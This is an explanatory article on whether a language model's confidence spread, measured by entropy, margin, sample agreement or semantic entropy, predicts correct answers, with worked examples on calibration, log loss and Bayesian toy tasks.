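# Does a language model's confidence spread predict whether its answer is correct?

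## What does it mean for a model's output to be sharp or diffuse?

A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text. Given some text, it assigns every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating until the response is complete. Because each step can involve a random draw, the same question can lead to different answers on different runs.

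A model's output distribution is sharp when almost all the probability is on a single option, and diffuse when many options share it. Researchers would like to use this spread as a warning sign, because a model's wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones. A calculation that gives the same result ten times in a row seems safer than one that gives six different results. Research on how far this holds is growing fast, but as of 2026 much of it consists of unreviewed preprints on small models with publicly available weights. The findings depend to a surprising degree on which distribution a study measures, and how.

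The relevant tasks have rules and an answer that someone can check, such as mathematics problems with numerical results, multiple-choice questions and Sudoku. Puzzles from ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, also qualify. In these, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the transformation that links them and applies it to a new grid. When a model's final answers to tasks like these are scattered, some of them must be wrong, since a properly set Sudoku, for example, has only one solution. But a thousand different poems written for the same request may all be good, so a diffuse output there shows only variety.

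### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of the network produces one number for each token in the vocabulary, a score that practitioners call a logit. Scores can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 5 to all three scores leaves them unchanged. A token that scores one point higher than another is always about 2.7 times as likely.

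Whoever runs the model can also choose a temperature, *T*, which divides every score before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the three tokens get probabilities of roughly 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At a temperature of 2, they get 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. At temperatures close to zero, nearly all the probability goes to the top token, and at very high temperatures all tokens become almost equally likely. Temperature never changes the order of the tokens, but it does change how sharp the distribution is, so a study's report of spread is incomplete without it.

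### Putting a number on spread

Sort the options from most to least likely, with probabilities $p_1 \ge p_2 \ge p_3$ and so on. The simplest measure of sharpness is the top probability, $p_1$. Another is the margin, $p_1 - p_2$, which is the lead of the first option over the second. Entropy takes in the whole distribution:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. It is zero when one option has all the probability, one bit for a fair coin, and $\log_2 n$ for *n* equally likely options, which is the maximum for *n* options. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives a more intuitive measure, the number of equally likely options that would have the same entropy.

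Raising the temperature of a single distribution never lowers its entropy, and the speed of the change depends on how much the scores vary. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) give a short proof of both results in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*.

The measures do not always agree. *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two questions with ten possible answers each. On the first, a model's answers split 50% to 49% between two options, and the other eight share the last 1%. On the second, one option again has 50%, but the other nine share the remaining half equally.

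| | 50 / 49 / rest | 50 / rest equal |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Margin | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Entropy | 1.10 bits | 2.58 bits |
| Equally likely options with the same spread | 2.1 | 6.0 |

The top probability is the same in both cases. By entropy, the first is sharper, because eight of the ten options have almost no probability. By margin, the second is more decided, because no other option comes close to the most likely one. Both results are correct, since entropy measures how widely probability is spread across all the options and the margin measures the gap between the top two. The question of how "sure" the model is could refer to either.

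The margin governs what happens under majority voting, the practice of sampling several answers and returning the most common. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a bound for this. With *K* independent samples, *n* possible answers and a margin of $\gamma$, the vote returns the model's most frequent answer with probability at least

$$1 - (n-1)\,e^{-K\gamma^2/2}$$

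With a target of 95%, the formula gives 53 samples for the ten-option case with the wide margin and about 104,000 for the one with the narrow margin. The bound is conservative, so the true requirements are lower, but the narrow margin still requires far more samples. Taking more samples only makes the vote more likely to return the model's most frequent answer, even if that answer is wrong.

Entropy is limited too, because it doesn't reflect which answer has which probability. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026), a preprint that tracks the distribution over final answers while a model writes out its reasoning, shows a case in which the answer 12 dominates at first and then loses probability to 18. Swapping the probabilities of 12 and 18 would leave the entropy unchanged. Across four benchmarks with discrete answers, the preprint found reasoning traces that had the same final answer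 and similar entropy curves but had moved between candidate answers in quite different ways.

### Two distributions for one question

"The distribution" can refer to several things that behave very differently. The network only produces next-token distributions. The probability of a longer text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. If each token has a probability of 0.95, a 20-token sentence has a probability of 0.36, and a 200-token reasoning trace has a probability of about 0.00004. A low probability for a whole response therefore mostly reflects its length.

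What a user cares about is the final answer. Write *x* for the question, *r* for a reasoning trace (the text a model writes while working towards an answer) and *a* for the answer. The probability that a fresh run ends on *a* is then

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\; p(a \mid x, r)$$

The left-hand side is the answer distribution. The last factor on the right is the answer-token distribution: the probabilities at the place where the model writes its answer, once one particular trace is already on the page. Nobody can add up all possible traces, so researchers estimate the answer distribution by running the model many times. The share of runs that match the most common answer is the agreement, an estimate of the top probability:

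$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{number of samples with the most common answer}}{\text{number of samples}}$$

Suppose that six in ten traces end in 12 and four in ten end in 18, and that after each trace the model gives the matching answer with a probability of 0.99. The answer-token distribution after each trace is then sharp, but the answer distribution across traces is close to even, at about 60 to 40. Someone who looked at only one run would see no sign of this split.

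*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a preprint, reports a small experiment with vision-language models, which take images as well as text. A model reasoned and answered, then did both again with all of the earlier text still in view. After the first round, the answer's probability carried some information about whether the answer was correct. After the second, the probability rose to near certainty, but accuracy did not improve. The preprint argues that an ordinary single trace raises the probability of the answer tokens in the same way, though less strongly, and that this can happen even if the trace does not contain the answer word for word.

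Cutting a reasoning trace at different points shows how the answer distribution turns into the answer-token distribution. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) cuts a trace off partway, lets the model finish it many times and counts the share of continuations that reach the original trace's answer, which it calls stability. This share estimates the answer's probability in the answer distribution when the cut is at the very start, and the answer-token probability when the cut is just before the answer. Partway through, correct answers were not always more stable than wrong ones, so some traces were already likely to end in a wrong answer from early on.

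A compact case of the disagreement comes from Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, faced a four-option question from HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks for the most sensible continuation of a short scene. The right option was B. The model wrote "D", and the entropy of its token distribution was 0.000 bits, as sharp as a distribution can be. Five sampled responses to the same question then gave D, A, B, D and C. The shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy is

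$$-(0.4 \log_2 0.4 + 3 \times 0.2 \log_2 0.2) = 1.92 \text{ bits}$$

The five draws were spread as widely as possible over four letters, with one letter drawn twice and the others once each. By this measure the model was close to guessing, although it was certain by the other measure.

The two figures are slightly hard to reconcile. If every run had given "D" a probability of 0.999 straight after the question, five runs would have produced five Ds more than 99% of the time. Something before the letter must have varied between runs, perhaps a few words of lead-in, but Mudgal does not explain what. The study is also unreviewed and used 20 to 50 questions for each pairing of model and dataset. Still, the pattern extended beyond this question. Mean token entropy was below 0.01 bits in 32 of 35 pairings, for both right and wrong answers. Sampling did not always expose the problem either. Another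 small model, Gemma3-1B, tended to repeat the same wrong answer on every run, so both of its distributions were sharp.

Temperature is also less predictable for whole texts than for single tokens. Software applies it token by token, and although raising it increases the entropy of each token's distribution, it doesn't always increase the entropy of the whole text. Mattei and Loureiro give an example using a toy language with two tokens and texts of length two. The first token is nearly a coin toss, 51 to 49. After the slightly likelier first token, the second is also nearly a coin toss, but after the other it is 99% predictable. Lowering the temperature makes the likelier first token more likely still, which favours texts whose second token is hard to predict. The entropy of the whole text works out to 1.55 bits at a temperature of 1, 1.52 at 0.5 and 1.55 again at 0.1. The effect is tiny,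 and whether it matters in real models is an open question, but it shows that lowering the temperature doesn't always reduce the spread of complete outputs.

### When different words mean the same answer

Counting answers is easy when they are letters. In free text, a model that answers "Paris" on one run and "It's Paris" on the next has not changed its mind, yet a plain count treats these as two answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed semantic entropy to deal with this. Their illustration gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Taken as three separate answers, these have an entropy of 1.36 bits. Merge the first two and the distribution becomes 0.9 against 0.1, with an entropy of only 0.47 bits. (The paper uses natural logarithms, which makes the figures 0.94 and 0.33.)

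The method samples several answers, sorts them into groups that share a meaning, and computes the entropy over the groups:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x) \log p(c \mid x), \qquad p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

Here *c* is a group and *s* is a sampled answer within it. Two answers go into the same group if, given the question, each logically implies the other, as judged by a second language model. When Kuhn and colleagues checked this second model against 300 answers they had labelled by hand, it was right 92.7% of the time on one dataset of questions and 95.5% on another.

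Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, added a version that doesn't need the model's probabilities. It uses the share of samples in each group as that group's probability, so it works on commercial models that return only text. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, illustrate the idea with a question about the capital of Canada. The four samples "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto" form three groups, and the entropy is 1.5 bits. If every sample is some phrasing of "Ottawa", the entropy is zero.

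Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong. In the study by Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The procedure treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer as doubtful. This problem nearly disappears on most structured tasks, because a program can compare letters, numbers or filled-in grids directly. Semantic entropy is then the entropy of the answer distribution.

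Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to catch what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They state that it does not help when a model is wrong in the same way every time. In a pilot test by Li and colleagues, about 12% of the wrong answers from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model came with ten identical outputs out of ten, so no measure of spread over those outputs could have flagged them.

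Entropies from different papers are rarely comparable, because the studies also differ in how they sample answers and scale entropy. Lyu and colleagues drew 40 answers per question at a temperature of 0.4, Mudgal drew five at 0.7, and Farquhar and colleagues drew ten at a temperature of 1. The number of draws limits the entropy a study can observe. With five samples, it cannot exceed 2.32 bits, however diffuse the underlying distribution. Some papers rescale entropy to a range from 0 to 1. Lyu and colleagues divide it by the logarithm of the number of different answers that turned up, so an even split between two answers gets the same consistency score, zero, as an even split among ten.

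### Ranking answers and pricing them

Once a study has chosen a distribution and a measure, the measure might rank answers well, so that right ones tend to score above wrong ones, or it might give a believable probability that each answer is right. A measure can do either without the other, and many disputes about whether confidence "works" come from confusing the two.

The usual score for how well a confidence measure separates right answers from wrong ones is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect measure scores 1, and one no better than chance scores 0.5. Only the order of the confidence values matters, so the AUROC works equally well for agreement, margin or entropy with its sign reversed.

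Believable probabilities are a matter of calibration. In the definition used by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a perfectly calibrated system that makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8 should get 80 of them right, and likewise at every other level of confidence. Real data never supply enough predictions at exactly 0.8, so the standard score sorts them into *M* bins of similar confidence. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, with larger bins counting for more:

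$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin *m* and *N* the number overall. An alternative, the Brier score, needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_j$ in an answer and the outcome $o_j$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} (c_j - o_j)^2$$

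Lower is better for both scores. Lyu and colleagues chose the Brier score as their main metric because the ECE changes with bin width.

Suppose a model gives ten answers, four right and six wrong, with a confidence of 0.95 in each right answer and 0.90 in each wrong one. Its AUROC is 1, because every right answer ranks above every wrong one. But the confidences are very poor as probabilities. With ten equal bins, the six wrong answers fall in a bin with a confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of zero, and the four right ones in a bin with a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 1. The ECE is therefore 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56, and the Brier score is 0.487. A second model assigns a confidence of 0.40 to all ten answers. Its ECE is zero, because 40% of them are right, and its Brier score of 0.24 is also much better. But its AUROC is 0.5, and its confidence can't help a user tell which four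 answers to keep.

The first model is much easier to fix. Anyone with a set of marked answers could find that 0.90 goes with wrong answers and 0.95 with right ones, then relabel those values as 0 and 1. This would calibrate the signal without changing its order. Relabelling can't make the second model's confidence distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because it has only one value. This is why corrections such as temperature scaling, which adjusts confidence using a fitted softmax temperature, can fix calibration without changing the order of the options for each question.

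Entropy is measured in bits, so someone must convert it into a probability before checking its calibration. Agreement, top probability and stated confidence (a probability that the model writes out in words or figures) are easier to misread, because they already lie between 0 and 1 and look like chances of being right. Both questions in the ten-option example have an agreement of 0.50, but the definition of agreement doesn't guarantee that half of such answers are correct.

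Calibration also depends on what the probabilities are meant to predict. Mattei and Loureiro distinguish next-token calibration from semantic calibration, which concerns the answers to questions. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a 30% chance of being the next word at many places in web pages, and it is the next word in 30% of them. The model's next-token probabilities are then calibrated for that word. But if web pages often name Sydney as the capital of Australia, the same probabilities may still be a poor guide to what the capital is.

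## Why would a sharp distribution indicate a correct answer?

The case for trusting a sharp distribution starts with how a language model learns. During pretraining, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens of an existing text. The penalty, called the log loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. Using natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.11 nats for a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 nats for a probability of 0.01. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average penalty.

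### The log-loss argument

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the training text gives A in a fraction *q* of cases. If the model gives A a probability of *p*, its average loss is

$$L(p) = -q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

The slope of this curve is $-q/p + (1-q)/(1-p)$. It is negative when *p* is below *q*, zero when they are equal and positive when *p* is above *q*, so the loss is lowest when the model's probability matches the true frequency. If A is the answer 70% of the time, a model that assigns it a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61 nats. The loss rises to 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, 0.76 at 0.9 and 1.39 at 0.99.

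Many reasonable-looking penalties don't reward a model for reporting the true probability. Suppose A is correct 70% of the time and the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the outcome (1 for A, 0 for B). A forecast of 0.7 would then have an average penalty of 0.42 and a forecast of 1 only 0.30, so training would push the model to exaggerate. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a scoring rule strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true distribution. Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper. According to a review by Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier devised his score in 1950 so that a dishonest forecaster could not game it.

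The result extends to any number of answers. If *r* is the distribution in the text and *p* the model's, the average loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_i r_i \log p_i = H(r) + \sum_i r_i \log \frac{r_i}{p_i}$$

The first part is the entropy of the text, which the model can't change. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. Waghmare and Ziegel also extend this to forecasts that depend on a question. The expected loss is then lowest when the forecast matches the true distribution for practically every question. A model that reached this minimum would be sharp only where the text nearly always gives the same answer.

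### From low entropy to high accuracy

No option is more likely than the top one, so $-\log p_i$ is at least $-\log p_1$ for every option. Entropy is the average of these terms and can't be smaller than the smallest of them:

$$H = \sum_i p_i(-\log p_i) \ge -\log p_1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_1 \ge e^{-H}$$

with *H* in nats. An entropy of 0.2 nats therefore guarantees a top probability of at least 0.82. The formula is cautious, because it is exact only when all the options with any probability are equally likely. At 0.2 nats, the lowest top probability that any distribution can have is about 0.95.

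| Entropy in nats | Entropy in bits | Top probability guaranteed by the formula | Lowest top probability possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 1.44 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

If the model is calibrated, these probabilities match how often its answers are correct. It should correctly answer at least 82% of the questions on which its entropy is at most 0.2 nats, and anyone can identify those questions without knowing the answers. This is the strongest argument for treating a sharp distribution as a sign of a correct answer.

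Predicting correctness from a sharp distribution requires a demanding kind of calibration, though. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes confidence calibration, which concerns only the top probability, from full calibration, which concerns the whole distribution. A model with only confidence calibration might be right on 90% of all questions where its top probability is 0.9, but do worse on the low-entropy ones among them. Selecting questions by top probability avoids this problem.

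High entropy is less informative about accuracy than low entropy. If one answer has a probability of 0.8 and a thousand others share the rest equally, the entropy is 2.7 bits. Four equally likely answers have a lower entropy, 2 bits, but each has a probability of only 0.25.

### Does training make a model calibrated?

Real training searches only the functions that one network can compute, so it never reaches the minimum of the log loss over all possible forecasts. The best of those functions need not be calibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows this with logistic regression, a simple method that fits an S-shaped curve. Half of the cases belong to class 0, with *x* spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half to class 1, with *x* spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true probability of class 1 is therefore 0 when *x* is below −1, 0.5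 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. The fitted curve rises smoothly through the values in between, so nearly all of its forecasts differ from the true probability. A constant forecast of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, but its log loss is higher than the fitted curve's.

Błasiok and colleagues replace the global minimum with a weaker condition, that no relabelling of the model's forecasts would lower its expected loss. A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when this condition holds. For example, if a model gives its preferred answer 70% on a group of two-answer questions but is right on only 60% of them, changing each 70% to 60% would lower its expected loss by about 0.02 nats per question. A large network could do this with a few extra layers, so a well-trained one has plausibly made such easy improvements already. Błasiok and colleagues acknowledge that this last step is a heuristic.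 They prove only the link between calibration and the lack of easy improvements.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole texts. The paper considers multiplying the probability of every text whose probability is above a certain threshold by the same factor, then rescaling so the total is 1. If the model's output exceeds the threshold more or less often than the training text does, a small change in that factor would reduce the loss, so training should remove the discrepancy. But the argument covers only a single threshold, so it guarantees much less than a low expected calibration error would.

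Answers to questions pose another obstacle, because a language model adjusts next-token probabilities and has no separate setting for the probability of an answer that means Paris. To make such answers less likely, it has to change its probabilities from the first token on, before the wording is fixed. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict calibration only where a network can easily work out its own answer distribution from the question alone. A network can plausibly do this for capital cities, but much less plausibly for a long calculation, where the answer depends on steps it has not yet generated. Their experiments fit the prediction, with base models well calibrated on short direct answers but not reliably so after a reasoning trace. They rigorously prove only one of the theory's three steps and support the others with weaker results.

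When reasoning traces disagree, the two distributions from the previous section also can't both be calibrated. In the earlier example, 60% of traces end in 12, 40% end in 18, and the answer-token probability is 0.99 after either. Suppose the answer distribution is calibrated, so that on questions like this the more common answer is right 60% of the time and the less common one 40%. The random draws that determine a run's trace add no information about the truth beyond what the question gives. A single run is therefore right about 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, yet it ends with a confidence of 99%. The log-loss argument might justify trusting agreement across runs, but not also the sharpness at the end of one run.

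The argument is also weaker for long outputs, because log loss measures how well a model predicts text that people wrote, whereas a reasoning trace is text that the model wrote itself. Even a small excess loss of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a thousand tokens, so the model's own texts can differ greatly from human ones. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) restates a 2020 result by Braverman and colleagues that, in the worst case, even a small loss on human text gives little control over what the model generates. Earlier studies had found that entropy per step rises as generated texts get longer. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) tested models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and found that this error builds up at a similar rate in large and small models.

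Even perfect calibration to the training text would not prevent mistakes. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove that a calibrated model must make up some facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. According to Kalai and colleagues, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Sharp distributions can still indicate correct answers, because a calibrated model with no information about a birthday should spread its probability over many dates. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, three times for the birthday of one of them, it gave a different wrong date each time. A sharp distribution can mislead when the training text repeats an error. If most pages give the same wrong answer, the forecast with the lowest log loss puts most of its probability on that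 answer.

### When entropy falls but the answer gets worse

Entropy depends only on the model's probabilities, not on which answer is true. Suppose a model starts with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 for three answers, and after some reasoning has 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. Its entropy has fallen from 1.52 to 0.57 bits. This is a large improvement if the first answer is true, but if the second is true, the probability of the right answer has dropped from 0.4 to 0.05.

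Studies often find that falling entropy is associated with correct answers. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (Gwak, Son and Kim, 2025) found that on problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, average token entropy declined towards zero in correct traces and stayed noisy in wrong ones. The definition of entropy doesn't require this pattern, so a theory has to explain it.

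Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, a preprint, separate becoming more certain from becoming more correct. Let *q* now stand for the question, *A* for the final answer and $c_{\le k}$ for the first *k* steps of a trace. The entropy reduction at step *k* is

$$\delta_k = H(A \mid q, c_{<k}) - H(A \mid q, c_{\le k})$$

and the true-answer gain is

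$$\Delta_k^* = \log \frac{p(\text{true answer} \mid q, c_{\le k})}{p(\text{true answer} \mid q, c_{<k})}$$

If several answers are valid, their probabilities are added together. In the three-answer example, if the second answer is true, the entropy reduction is 0.95 bits and the true-answer gain is −3 bits.

Their Proposition 1 states that entropy can fall without any true-answer gain, even on average. The proof is a small example. A model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each. Its next token is equally likely to raise the true answer to 0.9 or lower it to 0.1. Entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33 nats in both cases, but the average gain is

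$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{0.9}{0.5} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{0.1}{0.5} = -0.51 \text{ nats}$$

The model always becomes more certain, but half the time it favours the wrong answer. The true answer's average probability stays at 0.5. The average gain in log probability is negative because the logarithm falls more when the probability drops from 0.5 to 0.1 than it rises when the probability increases from 0.5 to 0.9.

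The preprint's name for the missing premise is the Stepwise Informativeness Assumption, or SIA. It requires that steps which reduce entropy also raise the log probability of the true answer on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta_k^* \mid \delta_k > 0\right] \ge \varepsilon_k > 0$$

The average is over questions and the traces the model generates, so individual steps can still mislead. The assumption applies only to steps that lower entropy.

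For example, suppose a model would end on A in 80% of runs and on B in the rest. The next reasoning step has a five in six chance of raising A's probability to 0.9, and otherwise lowers it to 0.3. The average must stay at 0.8 because the starting probability already accounts for every way the reasoning could continue. Entropy falls from 0.72 to 0.47 bits when A rises and increases to 0.88 bits when A drops. The entropy-reducing step brings a gain of 0.17 bits if A is true, but a loss of one bit if B is true, since it halves B's probability. Over many questions with this pattern, SIA holds only if the model's preferred answer is right more than about 85% of the time. A model that is right on exactly 80% of them, as calibration at the outset requires, would fail. Falling entropy therefore tracks correctness when the model already favours the right answer often enough, which makes SIA partly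 an assumption about how accurate the model is.

### What a model can learn from its training text

Training on text teaches a model that reasoning and answers are related. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove this using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the early steps of a reasoning trace carry information about its answer in the training data, and the model's distribution is close enough to the data's, then the early steps the model generates also carry information about its answer.

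But the answer in this theorem is whichever one the trace ends on, right or wrong. For example, half the worked solutions to a problem might use the right formula and end in 12, while the other half make a common mistake and end in 18. Once a solution shows its formula, a reader can predict its answer, so the reasoning carries one bit of information about the answer. A model that matches this text exactly has the lowest possible log loss, and its reasoning carries the same bit. Its entropy over the answer falls from one bit to zero on every run, but half of its runs end on the wrong number.

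Whether a sharp distribution indicates a correct answer depends on which answers the training data pair with each reasoning trace. Ordinary web text includes both correct and incorrect reasoning. Fine-tuning on checked solutions pairs reasoning with correct answers, and reinforcement learning can reward traces that reach them. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues therefore expect SIA to fail in base models and to become more reliable with such training, except on unfamiliar or adversarial questions and on problems beyond the model's ability. They don't derive the assumption from any training objective. In tests on sixteen open-weight models, they measured a related correlation along each trace because testing SIA directly would have required too much computation.

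### Right on average, wrong on a kind of question

A model can be calibrated on one set of questions but not on another. Suppose it answers 100 questions, each with a confidence of 0.8, and gets 80 right, so it is calibrated on the whole set. If it gets all 50 routine arithmetic questions right but only 30 of the 50 unfamiliar puzzles, then 0.8 is too low for the arithmetic and too high for the puzzles. A user who asks only puzzles gets correct answers 60% of the time. The model may even get one type of puzzle wrong every time, and the overall figures would not show it.

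Calibration also doesn't show whether a particular answer is correct. The answer to a Sudoku puzzle is either right or wrong, but a confidence of 0.8 describes how often the model succeeds across some group of questions that includes that puzzle. Knowing more about the puzzle can place it in a narrower group with a very different success rate.

The log-loss argument would cover every kind of question if training reached the exact minimum, because the model would then match the text on each question separately. Real networks might meet a weaker condition, that no easy improvement remains on the training data as a whole. Under this condition, Nakkiran and colleagues must also assume that no easy improvement remains on each test set separately. They consider this plausible when a test set resembles a reasonably large part of the training data, which rare puzzles do not. If a type of question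 made up a millionth of the training data, correcting the model's confidence from 70% to 60% on all such questions would lower the overall loss by only about 0.00000002 nats, so training could leave the model overconfident on them.

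## Does a diffuse distribution mean the model has missed the structure of the task?

A diffuse distribution sometimes means the model lacks the rule or fact a question depends on. But a diffuse distribution can have at least three other causes, and on some tasks even the best possible predictor has one.

### Four causes of spread

A distribution may be diffuse because the information given doesn't settle the answer. If someone draws a card from a shuffled deck, nobody has better than a one in four chance of naming its suit. Supplying the missing information shows whether this is the cause. If the prompt adds that the card is red, the model should split its probability evenly between hearts and diamonds.

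Some questions have several valid answers. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses a prompt that asks for a celebrated civil rights leader and lists five suggestions. Three are Martin Luther King, and the other two are Gandhi and Barack Obama. The entropy of these suggestions is 1.37 bits, but someone marking each one separately might accept them all. If most of the sampled answers are right, the spread only reflects the variety of valid answers.

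One answer can also have many wordings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Semantic entropy, the first term on the right below, leaves this variation out, so comparing it with the entropy of the exact texts shows how much of the spread comes from wording:

$$H(\text{text}) = H(\text{meaning}) + H(\text{text} \mid \text{meaning})$$

In the earlier example with "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", the total of 1.36 bits consists of 0.47 bits of disagreement about the city and 0.89 bits of variation in phrasing.

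Only the fourth cause, a missing rule or fact, means the model has missed the structure of the task. The same prompt lists five attempts at 33 × 849: 28,347, 1,490, 27,488, 3,409 and 34,561. The product is 28,017, so all five are wrong. The question gives enough information to determine the answer, only one number is valid, and the five attempts are not rewordings of each other, which rules out the other causes. Adding a worked method to the prompt tests this further. If the answers then cluster at 28,017, the model lacked the method or failed to use it unprompted. If they stay scattered, it probably makes mistakes when carrying out the steps.

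### Tasks where the right amount of spread is known

For most questions, nobody knows how much spread the available information justifies. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, built artificial tasks for which they could calculate it. In one, each sequence has its own random one-to-one mapping from 20 inputs to 20 outputs. A network sees some input–output pairs and predicts the output for a new input. Since no two inputs share an output, every output that has already appeared is ruled out, and the rest are equally likely. This distribution is the exact posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from the rules and the evidence so far. With *V* symbols and *m* distinct pairs seen, its entropy is

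$$H = \log_2(V - m)$$

The numbers are easier to follow with eight symbols:

| Pairs seen | Outputs still possible | Correct entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 7 | 2.81 |
| 2 | 6 | 2.58 |
| 3 | 5 | 2.32 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.58 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.00 |

After four pairs, the correct prediction gives each remaining output a probability of 0.25. It has 2 bits of entropy and its top choice is right only a quarter of the time, even though it uses everything there is to know. After seven pairs, only one output is left and the entropy should be zero. (The paper describes each pair as removing one bit, but by its own formula the first pair removes 0.19 bits here and only the seventh removes a full bit.)

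A sharp distribution early in the task would be a mistake. Suppose a network has seen four pairs, and the four remaining outputs are equally likely. If it gives one of them a probability of 0.91 and the other three 0.03 each, it is still right a quarter of the time, but its average log loss is 3.8 bits, compared with 2 bits if it spread its probability evenly. Training should therefore discourage such predictions.

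A network that missed the one-to-one rule would keep spreading its probability evenly over all eight outputs, so its entropy would stay at 3 bits. The correct entropy falls as the network sees more pairs, because each pair rules out one output. It is 2 bits after four pairs and 0 bits after seven. A diffuse distribution is therefore a sign of missed structure only when its entropy is above the correct value.

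Agarwal and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, with only 2.67 million parameters. On 2,000 new mappings, the entropy of its predictions differed from the correct value by an average of 0.003 bits. It could not have memorized the mappings, since 20 symbols allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them. Two different distributions can have the same entropy, so the researchers also compared the probabilities. For inputs that had not appeared before, about 2.7% of the probability would have to move for the model's distribution to match the correct one.

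They also tested a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simpler network without the attention mechanism that lets a transformer look up earlier tokens. It had about as many parameters and received all the pairs as one long input, but its entropy barely fell as the pairs accumulated, and its average error was 1.85 bits. This error is slightly odd because, if inputs never repeated, as the paper describes the task, a network that always spread its probability over all 20 outputs would be off by only 1.1 bits on average. But the paper also reports results for repeated inputs, where the correct entropy is zero, and these would raise the average.

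Other networks without attention did well. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary, had an error of 0.009 bits. Mamba, a newer design that also keeps a running summary, had an error of 0.010 bits. The transformer in this comparison had an error of 0.007 bits.

The second task was harder for the LSTM. It used hidden Markov models, in which a system moves at random between hidden states and produces a visible symbol at each step, with probabilities that depend on its current state. Each network received the probabilities for a new five-state system, followed by the symbols so far. Here the correct entropy rises as well as falls, because some symbols point clearly to one state and others fit several.

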